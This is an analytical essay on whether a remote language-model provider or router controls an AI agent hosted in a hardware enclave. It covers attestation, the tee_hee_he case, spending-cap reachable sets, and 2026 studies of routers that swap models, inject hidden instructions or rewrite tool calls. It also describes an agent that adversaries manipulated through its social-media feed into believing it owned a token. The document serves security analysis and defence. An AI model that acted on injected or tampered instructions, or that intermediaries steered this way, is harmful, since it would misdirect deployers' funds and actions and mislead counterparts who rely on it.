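# How an outside language-model API can control an agent hosted in an enclave

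## What an enclave proves about an agent, and where the proof stops

An autonomous agent is a program that repeatedly lets a language model choose an action and then carries it out, without a person approving each step. Such agents book travel, answer customers, trade and run social-media accounts, and some hold money. Whoever owns the machine an agent runs on can normally read its passwords, rewrite its instructions or post in its name without outsiders being able to tell. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) points to developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

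Since 2024 some developers have tried to settle the matter by running the agent inside an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor isolates this region so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its memory through software. Through remote attestation, the enclave can prove to a distant party which code it started with. A counterpart (a person or another agent that must decide whether to rely on this one) can then check that the program has no back door for a human operator.

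Many of these agents use a language model that runs outside the enclave. The strongest models are available only as an online service, so the program in the enclave sends its prompts to the company that runs the model (the provider) and acts on the replies. The provider can change, filter, refuse or record the prompts and replies. The hardware proof covers the program but not the provider. How much that matters depends on how an agent divides its work between program and model.

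### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into text. An ordinary program around it, the wrapper, supplies everything else: memory, passwords, a connection to the world. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The wrapper builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the recent history, whatever it retrieves from a memory store, and a list of tools the model may ask for.
2. The model answers with text. The answer may contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command, make a payment or publish a post.
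3. The wrapper parses the answer and carries out the call, using the keys it holds.
4. The wrapper adds the result to the history and starts again.

Grigor and colleagues formally define an agent as a pair (Core, T), where Core is the language model and T is the set of tools it may use. Given the transcript h so far, Core returns an output string y and a set of tool calls, each a pair (t, x) of a tool's name and its input. The results go onto the end of h, and the next step begins with the longer transcript. Core is probabilistic, so the same transcript can lead to different actions.

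The wrapper determines little of what the agent does. It can refuse a tool outside T and cap a payment if its author wrote a cap, but Core determines which post to publish or whether to sell. The wrapper also has nothing to compare an answer with. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that if someone tampers with a tool call on its way back, the agent executes the tampered version.

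### Enclaves, measurements and quotes

Intel's older enclave technology, SGX, isolates selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Whole-machine isolation suits agents better because a developer can move an existing service into the enclave largely unchanged. However, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that the counterpart then has to trust more code.

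A remote party cannot tell from isolation alone what is inside the enclave. The platform therefore takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the code and configuration it loads into the enclave. Changing one character of the code changes the measurement. The enclave then obtains a quote, a signed document that contains the measurement.

Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that offer TDX machines, describes how this works. The virtual machine requests a report from the processor, and hardware instructions fill in the measurements. A small separate enclave on the same machine checks that the report came from that machine, then signs it with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel. The signed report is called a quote. The host (whoever runs the machine) can withhold a quote but cannot forge one without breaking the hardware's security.

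Four fields of the quote matter most, and a counterpart checks each of them.

- The image hash is the measurement itself. The counterpart compares it with the value that the published code ought to give.
- The application-supplied data (Intel's term is report data) is a short space that the program inside the enclave fills as its author chose. A counterpart can send a random number and look for it there, which rules out an old quote. The program can also put a fresh public key there, so that the counterpart knows the encrypted connection ends in this enclave and not somewhere else.
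- The hardware version shows whether firmware and security patches are at an acceptable level.
- The signature chain connects the quote to the hardware maker's root certificate. If this check fails, the other fields are worthless.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the procedure. A public program f runs on a public input x and a secret input s and produces r = f(x, s). The signed document contains the measurement m of f and a commitment d = Hash(x, r), which f places in the application-supplied field. Anyone who has x, r and the source of f can recompute m and d and check the signature, while s stays private. If everything matches, f produced r from input x.

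The researchers also attacked their own implementation, changing a line of the program in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected every change. The cryptography should detect such changes by design, so the result mainly shows that they implemented it correctly.

### Which code runs, and whether it is any good

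A measurement is only a number, so a counterpart can learn from it only with the source code and a reliable way to connect the two. In *Dstack*, Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) describe one for the key-management service of their own enclave framework. They publish the source and make the build reproducible, so anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file. They record the file's hash in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, where nobody can replace it unnoticed. The enclave then measures the file it loads, and the counterpart compares the two hashes. Without the reproducible build, the counterpart could read the source and still not know whether the running file came from it.

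Some deployers, the people who build and launch an agent, do not want to publish their code. Their agent can then prove that "something ran correctly" and not much else, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The survey describes a workaround in which a language model inside an enclave reads the private code and issues a reputation score, which attestation ties to the code's hash. This could help, but the counterpart would have to rely on the auditing model's judgement instead of their own.

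Even a complete route from source to measurement only identifies the program. As Xie and colleagues write, "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". A wrapper that sends its passwords to the deployer every night still gets a valid quote, and only someone who reads the code will notice the leak. Jin and colleagues attested a program that ran a guardrail, a filter that sorts requests and responses into safe and unsafe. One of the filters they tried caught 54% of the unsafe items in its test. A quote proves only that the filter ran, and they warn developers not to advertise such a proof as a proof of safety.

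The code can also change after launch. Zhou and colleagues say that existing enclave platforms do little to stop a developer from replacing a benign version with a malicious one. The new version has a new measurement, but a counterpart will detect the change only by requesting a fresh quote and knowing which value to expect. In Zhou and colleagues' framework, a smart contract governs upgrades, so each change leaves a public record.

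### The case of tee_hee_he

The agent tee_hee_he began posting on X on 29 October 2024. Its deployers came from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project of the blockchain research group Flashbots. They had in mind agents such as Truth Terminal, a popular account whose human operators posted the model's output by hand. The operators may have copied the output faithfully, but followers could not check. In its post on the project, Nous Research called this the "mechanical turk problem", after the chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside.

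Their solution was to have the program in the enclave lock its makers out of the accounts. The deployers gave it the address and password of an email account. The program drove a web browser, confirmed that the email account had no recovery options, and replaced the password with one it generated inside the enclave. It did the same to the X account, linked that account to the email address, and removed phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions. It requested a quote only after all this, with the name of the X account in the application-supplied field.

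The published code requests a quote with that name only after the takeover, so a valid quote containing the name shows that the takeover happened. Attestation thus lets a stranger learn something about what a program has done on a machine they have never seen.

Not every part of the agent sat behind that proof.

| Part of tee_hee_he | Where it sat | What the quote covers |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Enclave | The system image |
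| Agent loop, posting every 30 minutes | Enclave | The code |
| Memory database | Enclave | The code that reads and writes it, not entries that arrive later |
| X and email passwords | Enclave | The code that creates, guards and later releases them |
| Ethereum private key | Enclave | The code that creates it and keeps it inside |
| API keys and other settings | Enclave, from the deployers | A hash of them, which outsiders cannot read |
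| X and the email service | Outside | Nothing |
| OpenRouter | Outside | The call to it, not its conduct |
| Language model | Outside | Nothing |
| Power supply | Outside, with the host | Nothing |

Exclusive control of the passwords was designed to end seven days after launch, when the program printed them to a log so that the deployers could recover the account. The published code included this release, so the quote covered it too, and a careful reader could tell when sole ownership would end. Isolation also did not guarantee that the agent would keep running, since Nous Research conceded that its staff could shut down the single machine that ran it.

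*We Know the Truth of AI Agent* (2024) works through the agent's actual quote. The post is by Phala, the company behind Dstack, the framework the agent ran on. Dstack records what it loads in a register that nobody can set back to an earlier value. The register starts at zero, and each new entry replaces its value with SHA-384(old value + entry), where SHA-384 is a standard hash function and + joins the two strings. Phala fed in three logged hashes and got the value in the quote. One was the hash of a configuration file that lists the agent's settings and identifies its program by the program's hash.

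That file also held API keys, so the deployers could not publish it. Phala instead produced a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It confirmed that a file with the right hash names the right program, while keeping the rest of the file hidden. The deployers could not have changed a setting without changing the hash, but outsiders could not read the settings, including any important ones the wrapper may have used, such as the name of the model to request.

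A sceptic in October 2024 could inspect the files that ran but also could not derive all of them from source. Nous Research wrote that anybody could download the code and reproduce the measurement, but Phala wrote that the operating-system image was not yet fully reproducible and that fully reproducible builds of the agent's own program were something to encourage in future. Two of the registers that Phala describes as recording the boot process contain only zeros in the quote it printed, which is the value of a register that has recorded nothing. None of this suggests foul play.

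Phala's later documentation, *Attestation Fields*, distinguishes a quick check, which covers the hardware and the application-supplied data, from a complete check, which also covers the operating system, the application and the firmware. A counterpart who runs only the quick check knows that a genuine enclave produced the quote but has not yet established which application is in it.

### Where the model's answer enters

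All these gaps have known repairs, which are to publish the settings, finish the reproducible build and check every field. Those repairs would not remove the agent's reliance on OpenRouter, an intermediary that receives prompts and forwards them to one of many model providers. Every thought that tee_hee_he posted came through it. Nous Research disclosed this, writing that the accounts, the memory database and the agent loop were inside the enclave, but that for the model queries "we are explicitly relying on trusting OpenRouter". The project's README file, in the copy indexed by Ecosyste.ms (2024), lists the same reliance among the current limitations.

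A router is well placed to break that trust. Xie and colleagues explain that it ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it can read the whole exchange in plain text. The agent cannot tell the provider's original response from a substitute.

The earlier formula, r = f(x, s), shows why a better quote would not have helped. It does not include a model outside the enclave. When the program calls one, the answers a₁ to aₙ that arrive over the network become further inputs, and the result is r = f(x, s, a₁, …, aₙ). The quote still binds the program and, if the program's author chose to include them, x and r. It guarantees that f computed r correctly from whatever answers it received, but it does not show where those answers came from. The tee_hee_he program requested its quote as soon as it had captured the account, so the quote would have been the same even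 if a person at OpenRouter had typed every later answer by hand.

More recent designs keep this arrangement. Jin and colleagues ran an agent in an Amazon enclave, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model, and used outside services for all model calls. The 54% filter was itself a language model, Llama Guard 3, which they reached through OpenRouter. The quote was meant to prove that the filter had run, but strictly it proved only that the wrapper had requested the filter's verdict. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that the published code specifies every outside call and that trusting the services behind those calls is "a choice for the verifier".

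Grigor and colleagues explicitly assume that each outside component, including the language model, behaves as its interface specifies, and they leave collusion between host and model provider out of scope. They reason that in many deployed agents the host runs only light connecting code, which is often the main target for attack. This seems a fair place to start, but the assumption covers the component that makes the decisions. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) instead treats models as untrusted until the system has measured them and added them to the agent's attested identity, which requires graphics processors that also support attestation.

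The wrapper can at least make sure it reaches the right address. Jin and colleagues suggest certificate pinning, where the code accepts only a server that presents a particular certificate, so nobody on the network in between can pose as the service. A counterpart who reads that code and checks the quote then knows which server the agent consults and what the agent does with the reply. The quote covers the wrapper and the address it calls, but it doesn't cover whatever runs at that address.

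## In what sense the model provider controls the agent

Whoever answers the wrapper's calls writes the text that the wrapper turns into actions. How much power this gives them depends on what the wrapper can do. They have far more power if it runs any command it receives than if it can only approve or reject a form.

### The reachable set

Let s be the agent's state at one step: its transcript, memory, settings and any counters the wrapper keeps. The wrapper builds a prompt from s, sends it and receives a response r, which can be any string of text. It then takes the action W(s, r), where W is the wrapper's code and doing nothing counts as an action. The reachable set contains every action that some response would trigger:

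R(s) = { W(s, r) : r is any possible response }

A party that can freely choose the response r controls the agent in state s, because it can trigger any action in R(s). The set R(s) is the extent of that control. If R(s) contains only one action, the choice of response makes no difference.

The provider also needs to know which response leads to which action. It can usually work this out, because it sees the prompt and the deployer has published the wrapper's code for others to check. An honest model would also have only the prompt to work from, so the provider could choose any action that the model could deliberately choose.

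Attestation helps the counterpart because the measurement identifies W, so someone who reads the code can work out R(s). The counterpart rarely sees the agent's memory, so in practice they look for a limit that holds in every state the agent could be in. This limit is easy to find for a short wrapper with a few narrow tools, but if the wrapper lets the model run arbitrary commands, the limit is close to anything the enclave can do.

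In computer security, *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes a program's permission, which covers what it may do directly, from its authority, which also covers the effects it can cause through other programs. In the paper's example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but he has authority to read it if Alice, who does have permission, sends him copies of the text. The provider likewise has authority without permission, since it holds none of the agent's keys but can cause the wrapper to use them.

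Miller and Shapiro also describe two ways to find an upper limit on authority. An analyst can look only at who may communicate with whom, which is safe but pessimistic. By that method, the provider might be able to do anything with the wallet, because it can reach the wrapper and the wrapper holds the wallet key. The analyst can get a tighter limit by also considering how the programs in between behave. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both kinds. R(s) is a limit of the tighter kind, and a stranger can use it only because attestation identifies the code.

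### A treasury with a spending cap

Suppose an agent manages the treasury of a small organisation. At each step the model may request one transfer. The wrapper carries it out if the amount is at most $1,000, the agent has made fewer than 24 transfers that day, and the recipient is one of ten approved addresses. Otherwise it does nothing.

While the daily count is below 24, R(s) contains "do nothing" and a million possible transfers, one for each amount from one cent to $1,000 to each of the ten addresses. Once the count reaches 24, R(s) contains only "do nothing" until the next day. Whoever chooses the responses can therefore move up to $24,000 a day, but only to those ten addresses. At that rate, a treasury of $500,000 would be empty on the twenty-first day.

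The details of the code matter. If the counter resets at midnight, 24 transfers just before and 24 just after would move $48,000 within minutes. The wrapper also needs a reliable date, and if it gets the date from the host, the host can affect the count. Small changes to the rules have large effects on what the chooser can do:

| Wrapper's rule | Most that can leave in a day | Possible recipients |
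|---|---|---|
| As described | $24,000 | The ten addresses |
| Every transfer is exactly $200 | $4,800 | The ten addresses |
| No limit on the number of transfers | The whole balance | The ten addresses |
| The model may add addresses to the list | $24,000 | Anyone |
| Payments follow a fixed schedule and the model writes only the note | The scheduled sum | The scheduled payees |

The worst case depends on who owns the addresses. If all ten belong to genuine suppliers, a hostile provider can overpay one and leave another unpaid, but it cannot take the money for itself. If an accomplice owns one of them, the same code permits theft. A quote can be used to check which addresses are on the list, but not who owns them. The cap also doesn't ensure that a supplier gets paid, because "do nothing" is always in R(s).

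Commercial services already enforce limits of this sort. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes signing services such as Turnkey, which keep a wallet's key in an enclave, away from the agent. A policy engine checks each request, and the enclave signs only if the request meets the rules. According to the survey, these policies can be richer than rules written on a blockchain, but they are harder for the public to audit. A counterpart would need to see the policy itself to work out the reachable set.

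### Influence, dependence and the off switch

Many parties influence what an agent does without controlling it in this sense. Anyone who writes to the agent changes its next prompt and makes some responses more likely. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying agents on blockchains and in enclaves. One described an experiment in which adversaries flooded an agent's X feed with messages about a token until the agent believed it owned that token. Such influence can be very effective, but it depends on how the model responds, and a better model might have ignored the messages. The company that trained a model also has influence, even when someone else runs it, because training shapes the model's responses in every state, but it does not let the company pick the response in the current state.

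An agent depends on anyone who can withhold something it needs. Whoever cuts off the model is in effect sending no response, which secures only one element of R(s): whatever the wrapper does when no answer arrives. Hu and colleagues point out that a banned account or a discontinued service can halt an agent instantly, and a game developer they interviewed said that most agents today collapse without data feeds or API access. The model provider can both cut the agent off and choose the responses it receives. A company that supplies share prices can also cut the agent off, but beyond that it can only influence the agent.

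The host can stop the machine, as Nous Research conceded in *setting your pet rock free*. Grigor and colleagues add that a host can delay, suppress or reorder what an agent sends. In the treasury example, the host could delay a payment, which may be costly, or prevent it, but could not redirect it to another address. The host also cannot read the traffic between the enclave and the provider, because it is encrypted.

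### The argument, premise by premise

The case for saying that the provider controls an attested agent has three premises:

1. The model's responses determine the agent's actions.
2. The provider determines the responses.
3. The quote contains no information about either.

If all three hold, a counterpart with a valid quote cannot rule out that the provider chose what the agent did.

The first premise holds for an agent that consults one model at each step and acts on the answer. The state s also matters, but much of s is a record of earlier responses, so a provider that has answered from the start has also shaped the state. The premise fails when the wrapper also bases its actions on other inputs. If the treasury asked three unrelated providers and made a transfer only when two of them requested the same one, no provider could cause a payment on its own, though it could still decide the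 outcome when the other two disagreed. Some actions involve no model, such as a payment the wrapper makes on the first of each month.

The second premise correctly describes what the provider can do, but perhaps not what it does. Ordinarily, nobody at the provider picks a response. The company runs a model, which produces text with some randomness, and the server sends that text. But the provider owns the server and can make it send any other text, and the wrapper cannot detect the change. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* remarks that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while others suspect them of running a different one.

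It would also be more accurate to say that control belongs to whoever last handles the response in plain text before the wrapper receives it, who may not be the model provider. Without a router, that is the provider. If a router sits between the agent and the provider, the router handles the text last and can overrule the provider. An intruder on the provider's servers, or an employee with enough access, has the same power for as long as the access lasts.

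The third premise is too strong. The quote identifies W, so it gives the counterpart a good deal of information about how responses become actions, but it doesn't show which response arrived or who chose it. The corrected premise still supports a narrower conclusion, that the counterpart can work out R(s) but cannot tell from the quote whether the named model or someone at the provider selected the action within R(s).

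### Objections

Tampering of this kind is probably rare at large providers, because they serve millions of customers and being caught steering one agent's wallet would cost them far more than $24,000 a day. This reasoning is weaker for an obscure router with little reputation to lose, and it does not apply to a thief with access to a provider's servers. The motive to tamper also grows with the stakes. A provider with no interest in a bot that posts jokes might have a considerable interest in an agent that trades the provider's shares or arbitrates a dispute in which the provider is a party.

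The provider's control over a particular agent depends partly on whether it can tell which traffic belongs to that agent. This can be hard when the agent sends short, generic requests through a router, where they mix with those of many other customers. Most agents are easier to recognise because their prompts repeat the same standing instructions and list of tools, and often include the name of the account. If an agent publishes its output, as tee_hee_he did, anyone with the provider's logs can match a post to the response it came from. Publishing the agent's code so that others can verify it also helps the provider, since the code may well include the prompt template. A provider that swaps in a cheaper model for all its customers changes the agent's behaviour even without knowing that the agent exists, although it does not then select any particular action.

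A strict wrapper leaves the model provider little to choose. This works well for the treasury, because a programmer can write limits on money as numbers. Limits on text are much harder to write. An agent that posts on social media can publish almost any message that fits the length limit, and no list of forbidden words picks out the misleading ones. The number of options is also a poor measure of the provider's control. The treasury has a million possible transfers but a modest worst-case loss, while an arbitration agent that can only answer "claimant" or "respondent" may decide who gets a house. Deployers use language models for decisions they cannot reduce to rules, so an agent whose model decides nothing important has little need for a model.

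In at least one field of US law, the word "control" covers a power that nobody uses, contrary to the remaining objection. The rules on foreign investment, in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, define control as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, "whether or not exercised". In the rule's examples, control depends less on the size of the stake than on what the investor can decide. A fund that buys 7% of a company's voting shares, along with the right to terminate its significant contracts, controls the company. An investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and some standard protections for minority shareholders does not.

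The parallel is imperfect because the same rule counts dissolving a company among the important matters. By that standard, a host that can permanently shut down an agent might also count as a controller. R(s) is narrower and covers the power to choose an agent's actions but not the power to end them. Still, the rule shows that defining control by what a party is able to do is coherent and sometimes useful.

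Political philosophers have debated the same point about freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), writers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with their choices at will, even if the interference never happens. Freedom requires protection that would still hold if the other party wanted to interfere. The entry also explains the main difficulty with this view, known as "cheap domination". If the capacity to interfere is enough, everyone is dominated all the time, because some group of people could always gang up on them. For example, the students in a lecture hall could drive out the professor if they all decided to.

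Users of X could band together to mislead an agent, and electricity companies could cut its power. If every such possibility counted as control, the term would be too broad to be useful. One answer from republican political theory is to count only those who are already able to act without first organising others. The model provider meets this test because it can change a response on its own server, during normal operation, at every step. The hardware maker also meets it, because it could sign a false attestation quote, but a counterpart who accepts attestation has knowingly decided to trust the hardware maker.

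The best reason to count the provider's unused power as control is the purpose of the enclave. Nous Research argues that even if developers promise to forget an agent's passwords, nobody can verify the promise. The attestation quote was useful because it showed that the deployers could not interfere, whatever their intentions. Accepting that reasoning for the deployer while relying on the provider's good intentions applies a different standard to each. This may be justified, since a deployer who owns the agent's token has more to gain from interfering than a distant company does. But that justification depends on the provider being trustworthy, which the hardware does not establish.

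### Proof-of-Guardrail: when attesting the wrapper is enough

Attesting a wrapper can still be useful when the model stays outside the enclave, because some questions concern only the wrapper. Proof-of-Guardrail, which Jin and colleagues published in March 2026, is for a user who distrusts the agent's developer. The developer advertises a safety filter but might skip it or run a weakened version, and will not publish the agent because its prompts are proprietary.

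The enclave loads and measures the public wrapper f, which contains the guardrail g, before f takes in the developer's private agent as a secret input. f then runs a small local server that stands in for the language model. The agent, built on the open-source program OpenClaw, has no other model to call, so all its inputs, tool calls and outputs go through this server, which applies g.

In a demonstration on Telegram, a user asked whether to invest $20,000 of savings in a newly launched token. The agent advised against it and attached an attestation to its answer. The enclave made responses 25% to 38% slower, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent.

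The proof is meant to show that g ran on the response. If g runs entirely inside the enclave, this holds whatever the main model sends. If the provider replaced GPT-5.1 with something else, g would still filter the text, and R(s) would contain only messages that g lets through. The user could rely on that without knowing anything about the main model.

The versions Jin and colleagues tested fall short of this because their guardrails relied on outside services. A fixed-rule filter, or a small model inside the measured image, would not have this weakness.

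Jin and colleagues list other limits themselves:

- Their fact-checking filter, Loki, makes mistakes, as Llama Guard does. It caught 81% of the non-factual responses in its test and recognised only 61% of the factual ones as factual.
- The guardrail has to be open source, so a malicious developer can study it and look for harmful responses that pass. A financial news agent could show a valid proof alongside false advice.
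- A private agent that can execute commands inside the enclave might get around the guardrail. They suggest accepting only prompts from the developer, and no executable code.

According to the paper, when the agent offers the proof itself, as in the Telegram version, the signed data includes the response but not the user's question. A bare "No" could therefore be shown next to a different question and still pass the check.

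These limits concern the quality of the guardrail and what exactly the document commits to. An attested wrapper can still show a user whether the developer ran a particular check, as long as the check is inside the enclave.

### What "autonomous" means

Deployers often describe attested agents as autonomous, but how much control that leaves the provider depends on which sense they mean. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* distinguishes two senses. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception, learning and experience instead of following pre-programmed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is what people usually mean when they call a program on a blockchain autonomous. According to the survey, modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy. Giving an agent a wallet adds neither, since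 it only automates payments.

When an agent in an enclave uses a remote model, its wrapper and its model run on different machines. The wrapper has some execution autonomy because the enclave protects it from tampering, though not from shutdown. The agent's intelligence comes from the model, which the server's operator can alter at any time. It would therefore be wrong to describe the whole agent as autonomous in both execution and intelligence.

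Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction between autonomy and sovereignty. An agent can be autonomous even if a higher power could take it over, but it is not then sovereign. By their definitions, an agent with a remote model can be autonomous but is not sovereign. Their interviewees disagreed about where current agents stand. One, who had built such an agent, said that it ran entirely in an enclave. Another observed that the models were not on the blockchain, so the agent as a whole was not really decentralised. In their own comparison, Hu and colleagues describe decentralised agents as sovereign and at low risk from any single point of failure. That seems right only for agents that do not rely on one company's model.

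Grigor and colleagues aim for a more exact property, host-independent autonomy, in their framework VET. This property requires that a verifier be able to authenticate every output they observe against a document that lists the agent's model, tools and methods of proof. It also requires that the host be unable to significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means, such as timing or suppressing messages. They authenticate individual outputs and describe the full property as a goal for future work.

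Grigor and colleagues' definition of autonomy mentions only the host. They note that the industry uses "autonomous" more broadly, for agents assumed to make decisions without significant influence from any external party, and they present independence from the host as the minimum. An agent could meet their definition even if its model provider dictated every word. Only their assumption that outside components behave as specified excludes that case.

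It is not obvious what this assumption requires of a language model. An interface normally specifies the format of requests and replies, so any well-formed reply satisfies it, including one that an employee typed. VET's formal model also requires the output to equal Core(h), the result of running the named model on the transcript h. For remote models, VET uses notarised records of the encrypted connection, which prove that a reply came from the named server. The assumption therefore has to cover the further claim that the named model produced the reply.

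VET assumes that providers behave well, so it cannot serve as evidence that they do. Bodea and colleagues do not make this assumption. They give the example of a company that uses one agent to analyse confidential records and another to fetch documents. The company must be able to verify which model and add-on weights the first agent uses before it trusts the result.

### What a counterpart may infer

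A counterpart can use the reachable set to test a claim they want to rely on, by checking whether it would remain true for every response the model could send. If it would, the code and the quote are enough, and it does not matter who runs the model. "This agent will never pay out more than $24,000 in a day" passes if the date is reliable. "This agent will never show its private key to anyone" passes if the code keeps the key away from both the prompt and the tools.

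Claims about the quality or origin of a decision fail the test. "This agent pays the suppliers who most need the money" and "no human chose this payment" are each true for some responses and false for others. For such claims, the counterpart can conclude only that if the endpoint returned what the named model produced, the agent acted on that model's judgement.

Someone who applies the test can still get it wrong. Xie and colleagues count the verifier's own checking software among the things that must work correctly for attestation to mean anything. The counterpart must also read the code correctly. If the counterpart overlooks a tool that lets the model edit the list of approved addresses, they will get the reachable set wrong even though the quote is valid.

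A response's source can also be a reason to trust it. Blockchain developers call a component that fetches outside data for a program an "oracle". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that an oracle can prove which website a weather report came from but not that it is raining. The survey adds that a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data. A counterpart may reason the same way about a well-known provider if the wrapper verifies that it is talking to that provider's server.

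A language model's answers are harder to check than a weather report, however. Anyone can compare a weather report with another station's or look out of the window, so a source that falsifies its reports will soon lose its reputation. There is no similar independent check on a model's answer to "which supplier should I pay first?" Two genuine runs of the same model may give different answers, and a response that someone at the provider wrote to favour one supplier could look just as sensible as either of them.

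## Substituted models, hidden instructions and rewritten answers

In 2026 several research groups measured what routers do with the text that passes through them. Some routers seem to swap the model or add instructions, and a few rewrite an agent's commands to attack whoever runs it. Evidence about model providers is thinner and comes mostly from their own incident reports, which describe faults and product decisions. The behavior of a dishonest reseller on an online marketplace doesn't show how OpenAI or Anthropic treats its customers.

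### Two places where the text is readable

A router like the one tee_hee_he relied on handles both prompts and answers in plain text. The deployer chose the router as the destination, so the encrypted connection ends there and certificate pinning does not stop the router from changing an answer.

Routers can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) retells an example in which a developer buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller buys from a larger aggregator, the aggregator uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter forwards the request to the company that runs the model. Everyone in the chain can read and change everything that passes through it. The developer configures only the first address, so a quote from the agent's enclave could confirm that address at most.

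People use routers for ordinary reasons, such as lower prices, one account for many models, and access from countries that a provider does not serve. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. Of the 25 for which a custom model address made sense, 23 let users supply their own credentials or address.

An agent that connects directly to the provider avoids all this, but the provider can make the same changes on its own servers.

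### Another model under the same name

The simplest change is to charge for a leading model, answer with a small, cheaper one and keep the difference. A router can also run a compressed copy of the requested model, which stores the weights with less precision. The copy costs less to run but usually loses some quality.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, distinguish full substitution from mixed routing, in which only some requests go to the substitute. If x is the prompt and π(x) is the probability that the router sends it to the substitute, the answers follow a mixture:

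P(answer | x) = (1 − π(x)) · P_named(answer | x) + π(x) · P_substitute(answer | x)

Because π can depend on the prompt, a router can send the real model anything that looks like a test. Tests would not be difficult to identify. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes a simple classifier that recognised 98% of common test questions while mistaking only 1% of real requests for tests. Asking the model for its name does not help either. In the same study, DeepSeek's model gave its name as ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, and a hidden instruction made every substitute give the name of the model it had replaced.

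In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", which resell access to leading models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 endpoints, each a single model at one of three popular services, by comparing the answers with patterns typical of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this test, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through all three resellers. The researchers do not extend these results to the other 14 services, and they excluded OpenRouter, the router that tee_hee_he used, because it discloses where it sends requests.

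*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a broader test that followed in November, covered 20 routers that sell OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, the researchers picked 25 questions that the official version usually answers correctly and cheaper models often miss. They asked each router and the official service every question five times, and flagged a router if the difference in correct answers was larger than chance would readily explain.

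Seven of the 10 routers that undercut the official price were flagged, compared with 2 of the 10 that matched or exceeded it. With so few routers, this difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). The flagged routers also fell short of the official service by very different amounts. One answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official service, while another scored 94% on Astra, compared with 99%.

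When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, it again flagged six of the nine routers it had flagged before, and it flagged two others for the first time. One of those two charged the official price and had passed the first round. It now sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and the 2026 Super Bowl had not yet happened, and sometimes answered the same questions correctly. This is consistent with the router sending some requests to an older model, although the test cannot identify the model.

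A flag shows that the answers differ but doesn't identify the cause, since added instructions, stored answers or changed settings could all lower a score. Passing also proves little. The test flagged only 4% of simulations in which GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, replaced a quarter of Astra's answers. Results also depend on the sample. *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026), a survey by BazaarLink, itself a vendor, found signs of substitution at only 10 of 171 endpoints.

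Substituting a different model changes how likely an agent in an enclave is to take each action, but not which actions it can take. With a weaker model, the treasury agent from the earlier example may pay the wrong supplier more often, but it still cannot pay anyone outside its ten approved addresses.

### Instructions the caller never sees

A router or provider can also run the right model but add text to its prompt. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start, strongly influences a model's answers. One hidden sentence favouring a particular supplier could bias every payment the treasury agent makes, without anyone at the router having to read the answers.

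The evidence that routers add hidden instructions is indirect and comes from billing data. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and report how many tokens each request contained. For the same question, Wu and colleagues found that the official service reported 36 input tokens, while each of three routers reported about 4,417. Each router's count included 4,224 tokens marked as cached, meaning the server had already processed the same text for an earlier request. A fixed block of hidden instructions would produce this pattern, but so would a router that falsified its counts.

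Five routers reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens for identical requests. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of them, and it had charged for the extra tokens. The router with the largest surplus mentioned disabled tools in its answers, which suggests that it added a coding assistant's instructions to every request. A programmer might not mind those instructions, but they would be out of place in an agent that pays suppliers.

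Small additions to a prompt can have large effects. In the study's pilot, Claude Opus went from 6 to 20 correct answers out of 40 after the researchers removed an instruction about refusals. They did not isolate the cause, so they treat this as a hint that the scores depend on the prompt.

### Edited answers and tool calls

Editing the answer gives a router the most precise control. Luo and colleagues represent a response as a pair (x, c), where x is the text a person reads and c is the part the wrapper executes, normally a tool call. A router that changes c chooses the agent's next action from the reachable set, whatever the model wrote.

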